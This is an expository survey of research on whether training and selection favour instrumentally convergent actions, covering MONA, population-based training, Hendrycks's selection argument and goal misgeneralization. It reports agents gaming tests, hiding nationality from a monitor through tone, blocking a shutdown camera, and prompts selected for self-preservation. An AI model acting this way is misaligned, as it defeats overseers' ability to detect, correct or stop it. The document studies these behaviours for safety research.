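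After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. Across ten runs, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the agent's own tests but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA scored higher. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

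The second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model first wrote a summary without mentioning nationality, and a monitor checked that the summary didn't mention it. The model then made its decision from the summary alone. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

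MONA came close to 0.4 and ordinary training went well above it, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinary agent had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. In its summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but hardly affected MONA's. The monitor did not drive the agent to hide the information, since the result was much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

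The behaviour in the third experiment is the closest to a convergent action. In a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. By first pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent can keep the episode going and score with both boxes. Blocking the camera is therefore a miniature version of preventing one's own shutdown. The agent gives up a few hundredths of a point to do this and gains a whole point later.

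*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data the original team released for its neural-network version. The ordinary agent used the camera trick 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. These figures confirm what the original data show but don't come from an independent run of the full experiment.

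Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always used the trick. The agent unlearned it and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is the best evidence that scoring by the step weakens the behaviour. The earlier comparison would have given the same result if the agent had never discovered the trick. In another variant, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead training could count rewards before the trick appeared.

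The programming experiment is less clear on this point. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the lead researchers, why MONA did not also learn to write trivial tests, since these would score as well as thorough ones if the first step were scored only for correctness. Lindner replied that the untrained model was unlikely to write trivial tests and that the scoring model probably gave thorough ones higher scores, though the team had not tested a score based on correctness alone. Part of the result may therefore come from the model's initial behaviour and the scoring model's bias towards thorough tests. Scoring each step separately removes the extra reward for setting up a later gain, but it does not select against a set-up action that leaves the step's own score unchanged.

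A fourth experiment, which the team left out of the main results, shows that counting later rewards doesn't guarantee a long-run strategy either. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher price limit in half of them. By taking turns to win, they could have bought everything for almost nothing. Agents trained on the whole series tried various ways of colluding, including coded bids, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to problems in the learning set-up.

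### What the method costs

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan experiment, the whole difference came from behaviour that the designers didn't want. In other tasks, MONA could make the system less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but proved brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since an overseer would not have seen its value in advance.

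Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example makes the method look worse than it is. Commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it, and many surprising computer moves make sense once people look about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player.

If the approval for each action equals the return that an expert would go on to earn after it, then in theory an agent that maximises the MONA score does at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert's choice at every step, which is why MONA can do better than imitation. If approval were based on the best possible policy, the agent would find that policy.

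A real overseer has to estimate these values. Without any approval, the agents in the camera grid had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the camera trick. In the best of these runs, the agent never used the trick but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

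The developers intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they expect people to be able to detect and correct reward hacking.

### Whether approval brings long-run strategies back

In 2020, before MONA, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training on human approval may not prevent long-term scheming, because approval depends on what the overseer expects to happen. Suppose an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, without realising that it would sell well because it was persuasive propaganda. Training would then reward the first step of a long-term plan.

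Lindner accepted in the interview that the best-scoring policy might do this, but he doubted that training would find it through small local improvements. Filan answered with an admittedly unrealistic story about an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to produce a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer expects to be pleased with it later and so approves of it now. A slightly stronger chemical then gets slightly more approval, and so on. Lindner did not object to the story's logic, and said that such approval lets the eventual outcome leak into the score for the present step.

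The danger seems greatest when an overseer can foresee a good result but not the bad way it will come about. An overseer who foresees neither has no special reason to approve the step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous combination is uncommon when people think through an action's consequences. He agrees that it could occur with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. In the loan task, some traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

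An experiment in the same task shows that outcomes can affect approval in this way. Approval for a summary depended on how well a fixed copy of the model scored when it used that summary to make a decision. Training still covered only one step, but the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality. Multi-step reward hacking had returned, with the copy carrying out the second step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. In the extreme case, an overseer who waited for the final reward and passed it back to each step would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

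A strict one-step method can also favour a long-run strategy by accident, if each step of that strategy looks best at the time. A longer horizon doesn't always improve long-run results. The researchers constructed one decision problem in which counting one step leads to a total return of 91, the highest possible, while counting two leads to −91. They therefore offer no guarantee, even with perfect optimisation. The method also can't exclude long-term goals that a model has acquired for other reasons.

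Convergent actions are a difficult case for approval because they are so often useful. An overseer judging whether a step will help later has good reason to approve of acquiring more money, computing power or access. MONA would then reinforce these actions immediately, even if their benefits came long after the episode ended. For example, if a coding agent asks for administrator rights in case it needs them later, MONA will make such requests more common if the overseer sees them as sensible preparation, and rarer if the overseer thinks the agent should work with the access it has.

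## What selection by long-run results favours

When an overseer's approval sets the score, later results affect it only as far as the overseer foresees them. Other kinds of selection use the actual results over many episodes. The benefit of acquiring a tool on the last step of one job can then outweigh the loss in that job's score, because the tool helps in the next job. The action becomes more common only if agents that have been acquiring tools are compared with agents that haven't. Population-based training makes this comparison during training, and developers, users and markets make it afterwards.

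### Giving up reward now for more later

The clearest experiment on this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which uses two tasks small enough to show whether a learner sacrifices present reward for future reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in the data it will meet later. The incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the change would improve performance but the learner doesn't learn to make it.

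In the prediction task, the learner forecasts two random numbers every round. Both average zero, so 0 is the best forecast for each. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number on the next round will be exactly 0. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but it eliminates the error on the first number, so the total falls to about 1.25.

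Learners trained by gradient descent alone did not discover this. Each update compares a forecast with the number that has just appeared and, on average, moves the forecast back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. At regular intervals, this method ranked the learners by their error on the interval's last round and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, many learners now kept their second forecast high, although the error measure had not changed.

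The reinforcement learning task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more on the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Gradient updates with a discount factor of 0 adjusted this number. Agents almost always learned to defect with these updates alone, but they often learned to cooperate with population-based training, particularly in large populations and with short intervals between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well over time, and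 frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread.

Cooperation also appeared when the method copied agents after every round and judged them only by that round's reward, so it did not depend on counting results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent's actions are correlated from one round to the next. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it earns 0, while a steady defector earns −0.5. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, and the method may copy it, but after that the defectors earn −0.5 a round.

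To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted agents according to their total reward over the interval. Agents then learned cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. So a long scoring period can favour sacrifice, and so can a short one if the method compares whole policies that have already been running for a while.

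Q-learning, which sometimes led agents to give to the next day's agent, is a weaker example than it first appears. Over 30 runs, 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, but the researchers had given every agent an artificial first memory in which defecting went badly, and had started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect.

These tests prove that selection can favour an investment without any planning, since a policy consisting of one number can't plan. They are weaker evidence of how strong the effect is elsewhere, because they replaced a fifth of the population every few rounds, far more often than anyone compares finished language models, and the investment produced a net gain after a single round.

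### The news recommender and the remedy

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small network trained to predict clicks chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and seeing any article in the top position increases their interest in its topic. The network's predictions could improve because it had learned to predict its users better, or because it had ended up with users who were easier to predict.

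The researchers compared 20 ordinary recommenders with 20 under population-based training, which selected them by accuracy, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

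Shaping one's audience is closer to a convergent action than cooperating in the small game is, because a predictable audience would help with many aims. But some change in the users is unavoidable in the simulation, even with ordinary training, so the only evidence is the difference between recommenders trained that way and those given population-based training. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60 per cent, and caused less change below that level.

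The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment on each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage in the comparison. In the two small tasks, this reduced the behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time in a population of ten with copying after every round. Context swapping failed on the news site, where users changed about as much as before. The copies of the site became less alike, so what a recommender had learned on one was less useful on another.

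### Later tests, including language models

One of the researchers later considered giving the same tests to pre-trained language models. But the tests were built for learning algorithms, and someone would have to tell a finished model what to maximise. If the model then cooperated with its future self, it might only be imitating the many people in its training text who plan ahead. One suggestion was to run the test in an invented language, unlike anything in that text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also leaves open whether realistic training favours predictors that ignore the effects of their own predictions. A prediction can influence its outcome in many ways, such as through people's reactions or other AI systems that try to predict it, and it is hard even to define what ignoring all of them would mean.

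In a more recent experiment, selection acts on the prompts given to a model rather than on the model itself. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money. In each of 25 rounds, it worked out a sum with five-digit numbers and received 100 units for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

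A wrong answer cost 500 units in one market and nothing in the other, where agents instead paid 1 unit for every token of output (a word or piece of a word). The pressure was about equally strong in both at first. An average agent in the first market got 37 per cent of answers right and lost about 215 units a round, while an average agent in the second used 309 tokens and lost about 209. Either would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or their results.

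By the last round, agents in the first market answered 94 per cent of questions correctly. In the second, token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy to 10 per cent, though that market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. Its prompts had gained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, all surviving prompts descended from one founder.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, so rewording alone may tend to make prompts more careful, though the change was not statistically significant. If that tendency is real, it could explain part of the rise to 94 per cent under selection, while the fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection's effect because it happened despite the tendency.

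Agents that gave short answers saved money, which kept them in the market. In effect, the market selected for a crude form of self-preservation in agents that didn't know they could go bankrupt. The experiment didn't test investment, because the saving came in the same round as the short answer. It also used only one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or otherwise interacted. But it does show that a population can adapt to long-run survival while every model parameter stays fixed.

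### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that pressures like these will shape AI systems in the real world. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones (he calls this retention), and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. He also expects natural selection to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

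Two of his examples are convergent actions. An AI built tightly into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to still be running later. An AI that gains influence and resources can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep using it. He also argues that an agent willing to break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it, and so will tend to do better.

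AI systems clearly vary, since companies release many models and customers adapt them with different prompts, tools and further training. Boudry and Friederich object that this variation is unlike biological mutation, because engineers often make large changes on purpose and with some idea of the effects. Deliberate design affects how quickly and in what direction AI systems change, but selection can act on designed differences as well as accidental ones.

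Retention holds too. Hendrycks counts both exact copies of a model and the reuse of its designs, data and training environments in a new one. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that reproduces only by copying its file does not evolve, because its copies never differ. Selection can still favour one existing model over another, but further change requires someone or something to alter the copies. Boudry and Friederich add that AI companies constantly borrow ideas from one another, so a useful trait can move between product lines, which makes it harder to tell which model descends from which.

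Some models also plainly spread more than others. But the three conditions together imply only that selection will happen, not which traits it will favour, so Hendrycks has to show for each trait that it goes together with success. He writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition", but this isn't so, because people can preserve and copy a system that does nothing to protect itself. An AI that is easy to switch off may even sell better for that reason.

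### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this gap. They argue that the results of selection depend on who decides which individuals reproduce, as in the breeding of docile animals. Biologists commonly call a species domesticated if people control its breeding. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Present AI systems are more domesticated than cats, because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. In Boudry and Friederich's view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild.

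Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. A seller might find that customers want an agent that gathers as much access as it can. But the reply does show that competition alone is not enough to predict selfishness.

Hendrycks answers that competition will weaken the control people have. He argues that AI development already gave up transparency for performance when it moved from rule-based programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Boudry and Friederich point to other dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers care about it and crashes are public. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation.

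They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a reactor can fail in a fairly small number of well-understood ways, while a general AI system has many possible uses and its designers can't easily inspect how it works. They note that breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is only partly comforting, since by their own account breeders sometimes got crops that had turned poisonous. The airline comparison is also imperfect because a crash is hard to miss, while an agent that has quietly collected more access than it needs may look to its owner like one that works well.

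### What selectors can't see

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. They answer that this assumes what it is meant to explain, because only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to hide it. Their answer counters the idea of a scheming agent that appears without explanation, but not the simpler possibility, also in Hendrycks's paper, that selection favours systems that merely appear useful. Such a system needs only a habit that evaluators overrate and doesn't have to be selfish beforehand.

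*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That allocation is the system's fitness. If fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving evaluators, selection favours both. A system with a real usefulness of 10 that evaluators rate at 10.5 will outgrow an equally useful one rated at 10. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of being overrated by people, but a test that rewards finished work could still favour an agent that finishes more by taking more resources.

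Harris's model also shows how selection over generations differs from selection on a single score. Long-run success depends on the long-run growth rate of a system's descendants, which he calls its lineage exponent. Suppose one system has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have 1.1, while another has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. The second system is less fit itself, but its descendants are fitter, and its line overtakes the first after eight generations of descendants. By then it is 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.30 times its original size, compared with 2 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 4.29 times for the first, and the gap keeps widening.

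Fitness need not rise, because a line of AI systems may design worse and worse successors. Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest reachable fitness if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of faithful copies of itself. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and any changes to their designs in response to how people or other AIs behave.

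Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model has nothing to gain from deceiving people once it is in use, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is right about an individual conversation, which doesn't change the model's parameters. But users' reactions can influence which models a company keeps and how it trains the next ones. If users prefer a model that misleads them pleasantly, its spread does depend on whether the deception succeeds.

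### Two cases

Hintze's experiments are a small-scale example of reproduction without a breeder. They build on earlier work with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and evolve. Hintze's organisms are tiny language models with up to about 1.2 million parameters. Each one outputs text that serves as its genome. A program called "the box" runs this text as code, which trains a new model on the same text, and the new model then outputs the text in turn. The box never inspects a genome or chooses which organisms should do well.

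All three of Lewontin's conditions can hold here. In three successive generations of the first organism, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal, because nearly any change to the code stopped it working. Hintze then added a long comment that the code ignores. In one offspring the word "ever" in the comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake. Over longer runs, selection improved the organisms. When only part of a genome affected survival, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

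Selection also lowered the rate of copying errors. This resembles the classic convergent goal of protecting one's aims from change, but these organisms have no aims. They are networks that have memorised a text, and those that memorised it more exactly left more working offspring. So Hendrycks is right that selection can produce something like self-protection without intention. The result is just as consistent with the domestication reply, since the organisms became good at what the box required and nothing in the experiment suggests a general drive for dominance.

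The second case involves a far larger model and no self-copying. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and soon announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer.

GPT-4o persisted without needing to aim at persisting. Its users protested its removal, and its training can't have rewarded it for preventing a removal that happened long afterwards. This is still close to the mechanism Hendrycks describes, in which a system survives because people have become reluctant to give it up. The change to GPT-5 matters more for selection than GPT-4o's return, because it passed a version of the popular trait to a successor.

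The domestication reply explains the same events at least as well. A company kept a product its customers liked, much as a breeder keeps breeding a popular dog, but it could still change its mind, and it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The case is therefore good evidence that selection by users can preserve a model for traits its developers had not prioritised, but it is not evidence that the model had a drive to survive.

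### When delayed benefits can make an action spread

Selection over many episodes will favour a convergent action only if its gains last into later episodes and copies inherit the behaviour. It also requires that whoever decides what to copy either doesn't notice the behaviour or doesn't object to it.

Ordinary training mostly doesn't meet the requirement that gains last, because each attempt starts afresh. Agents in everyday use, however, may keep files, notes, accounts and permissions from one job to the next, so an agent that acquired access last month may do better work this month. Systems that learn continually from their users, like the simulated recommender, can also meet the requirement during training.

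Under current practice, copied models easily meet the inheritance condition, and copied prompts carry over much of what made an agent successful. A newly trained successor inherits less, depending on how much of the old data and training method its developers reuse. If an agent acquired access through its own history of work, copying its parameters doesn't copy that access, so only the tendency to acquire access spreads.

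The most uncertain part is whether the people selecting AI systems notice power-seeking. Developers look for it before release and can train against what they find, and a customer may stop using an agent that takes too much. But they can judge a system only by its visible behaviour, as Boudry accepts, and they have little reason to object when acquiring resources helps with the job. They probably overlook or accept modest actions, such as asking for broad permissions, but do so much less often with open resistance to being switched off.

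Under proportional reweighting, the better tool needed 60 rounds to spread to half of all attempts. If each round were a new generation of models and a company released four a year, that would take 15 years. People can copy and replace prompts and agent set-ups far more often, so this kind of selection may affect them long before it much affects the underlying models.

All these estimates assume that people still choose what to copy. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts a similar distinction, and both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous. They disagree about how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026),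 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying affordable measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that this principle has often blocked useful technologies, but he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, by Rana and Singh (2026), argues that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

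Hintze asked nine leading language models to write code for a miniature model that replicates itself, and five produced one whose offspring could also reproduce. But according to Hintze, it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a successor what it has learned. Copying its own file would be much cheaper, but exact copies don't evolve.

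## When a selected action becomes a goal

Gradient descent, developers and markets all select an agent by what it does. If they have favoured acquiring the better tool, the agent may have learned any of the following:

- a habit: it fetches the tool when the start of a job looks the way it did in training
- a computed step: it works out that the tool will raise its output, and fetches it for that reason
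- a goal: it wants to have tools, whether or not it has a use for them

If every job in training lasts ten steps and offers the same tool on the first, all of these score 10.8, so the score can't favour one over another. They behave differently in new situations. In a three-step job, for example, fetching the tool returns 0 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 from working without it. They might also behave differently when a new tool looks unfamiliar.

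| New situation | Habit | Computed step | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tool, familiar look | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Useful tool, unfamiliar look | Ignores it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Useless tool, familiar look | Fetches it | Ignores it | Fetches it |
| Useless tool, unfamiliar look | Ignores it | Ignores it | Fetches it |

Real agents may value a tool both for the output it adds and for its own sake. Suppose an agent cares about its output but also values owning the tool at 0.5. In a ten-step job, an agent that cared only about output would gain from fetching the tool on any of the first four steps. The mixed agent would fetch it as late as step 7, losing 0.4 in output. If training offered the tool only on step 1, both agents would act the same way. Training that also offered it on steps 6 and 7 would select against the extra 0.5.

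The distinction matters to anyone who wants to stop the behaviour. Changing the cue is enough to break a habit. An agent that fetches tools because it has worked out that they serve another goal has no reason to fetch them once they stop being useful. But an agent that wants tools for their own sake will keep looking for ways to get them.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a resource stops being scarce. Their agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. Matthew Barnett had suggested the task in 2019.

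Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it left the remaining chests shut and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner.

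Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This worked well in training, where every key could open a chest. They suggest that key collection was also easier to learn, because an agent succeeds at it more often than at opening chests. Even if training had included surplus keys, the pressure against collecting them would have been weak. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour would have lowered the value of the later chests by only about 5 per cent.

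Collecting keys is a small example of resource acquisition, and the result shows that an agent can keep doing it after it stops being useful. An agent that worked out whether it needed each key would have left the surplus ones. But the keys looked the same in both sets of mazes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent had a habit or a goal. Its attempts to reach keys in the display suggest a habit, since they look like a response to the picture of a key. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks directed at something, and say that their work doesn't demonstrate a network that runs its own search for ways to reach a goal.

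Another of their tests shows how hard it can be to tell which goal a network has learned. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, though the reward had always been for the coin.

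Which objective an agent learns can also depend on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* extended this work to more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. The agents detected the target through one particular colour channel. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the agent's preference. So even a complete description of the tasks and rewards may not be enough to predict whether an agent will come to value a resource for its own sake.

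### How much variety it takes

More varied training can correct these errors. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests task in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents overvalued keys until about 10 per cent of the levels had more keys than chests.

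Their first theorem shows why a small share may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on levels where both goals call for the same actions, and at most 1 on each of the others. So if 1 per cent of levels separate the goals, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best can end with this agent, though the theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

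This is a particular problem for instrumentally convergent actions. Money and access are useful in nearly every task, so few training tasks will separate an agent that uses them as a means from one that wants them for their own sake. If a tool helps in 99 tasks out of 100, only one task discourages fetching it for its own sake. Developers would have to deliberately add tasks where the tool doesn't help.

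Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to automate this by choosing levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret on exactly the levels where training would correct it. In their second theorem, they prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its return on any mixture of levels is within that same margin of the best return. The guarantee assumes that developers can create the levels where the goals differ and can reward the right behaviour in them.

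In practice, the method has to estimate the best possible return. One version used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the estimate was too low and the method overlooked those levels. The most flexible level-choosing method then did worse than ordinary training. When it used the exact best return instead, it prevented the error even when the original mixture had only one separating level in 100,000.

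A language model that nobody had trained on this maze showed a weaker tendency to go towards keys. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a text map to a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On maps with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same maps without a key.

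The model left the useless key alone in 83 per cent of the runs without a door, so it clearly wasn't pursuing keys regardless of their use. In the other runs, it may have been following a weak tendency learned from text and games in which keys usually matter. The prompt also explained what keys were for, which may have made this one seem relevant.

### When the reward itself values a means

In the cases so far, the reward was correct but the agent learned something else. Developers can also mistakenly reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can do a lot of damage.

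Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state has only a small probability ε of reaching the means on each step. From the means, it can stay or go on to the end. After the end, it returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, one full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state. The round yields 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do.

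If the developers reward the means with 1 instead of −1, going round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stay at the means for ever. It will average −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. Any reward for the means above about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the end, has this effect.

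The example depends on two features that Marklund and colleagues expect to find elsewhere. The end is very rewarding but the agent can't return to it often, and the means has little value in itself but the agent can get it repeatedly. Money and influence fit this description fairly well, because an agent can accumulate them every day, while the projects they were meant for may take years.

Learning a reward function from human choices could easily cause a mistake like this. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but care about her health. Common methods assume that a choice reflects only the rewards within the options shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count what they expect to happen later, and compare single steps from the same starting point, such a method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward.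 In the example, the means would then get a reward of about 18.6 and the end about 19.8, both relative to the common state.

An agent that adds up these rewards over a long period will stay at the means. MONA's approval scores also reflect long-run value, but MONA scores each step separately. An agent at the means would therefore compare only the 18.6 for staying with the 19.8 for moving on, and would move on.

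The theorem concerns agents that maximise a faulty reward perfectly, so it doesn't show that a network trained on the correct reward would come to value a means. If the network did, staying at the means would average −1, and training would discourage staying, provided the agent had tried it. In the keys-and-chests training, the agent had no surplus keys to collect, so training couldn't discourage collecting them.

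### The dispute over reward

Reward can become a goal too. A reward-seeking agent might acquire tools only because it expected a grader to reward the result. Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against expecting such agents, and the discussion that followed centred on how far knowing what would score well lets one predict what a network will learn.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to find such policies over time. He regards model A having a lower loss than model B as a strong, though not conclusive, reason to expect training to produce A.

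The size of the advantage depends on how often the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5 out of 100 correct answers, and an agent that thinks about the grader can satisfy it in those cases too. This agent scores 100, and one that only does the task scores 95. Under proportional reweighting, if reasoning about reward starts out in 1 per cent of attempts, it would appear in half of them after about 90 rounds. With a grader that wrongly fails only 1 correct answer in 100, it would take about 460 rounds.

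Turner objects that selection arguments don't explain how a network would come to reason about reward. If an agent earns reward by turning right towards the exit of a maze, the update strengthens whatever computations distinguished the exit from a wall. Those computations need not refer to the place in the computer's memory that holds the reward. Turner compares selection arguments to the reasoning of a gunsmith who concludes that wolves will evolve rifles because rifles would make them much fitter. Wolves would benefit from rifles, but no series of mutations would produce them.

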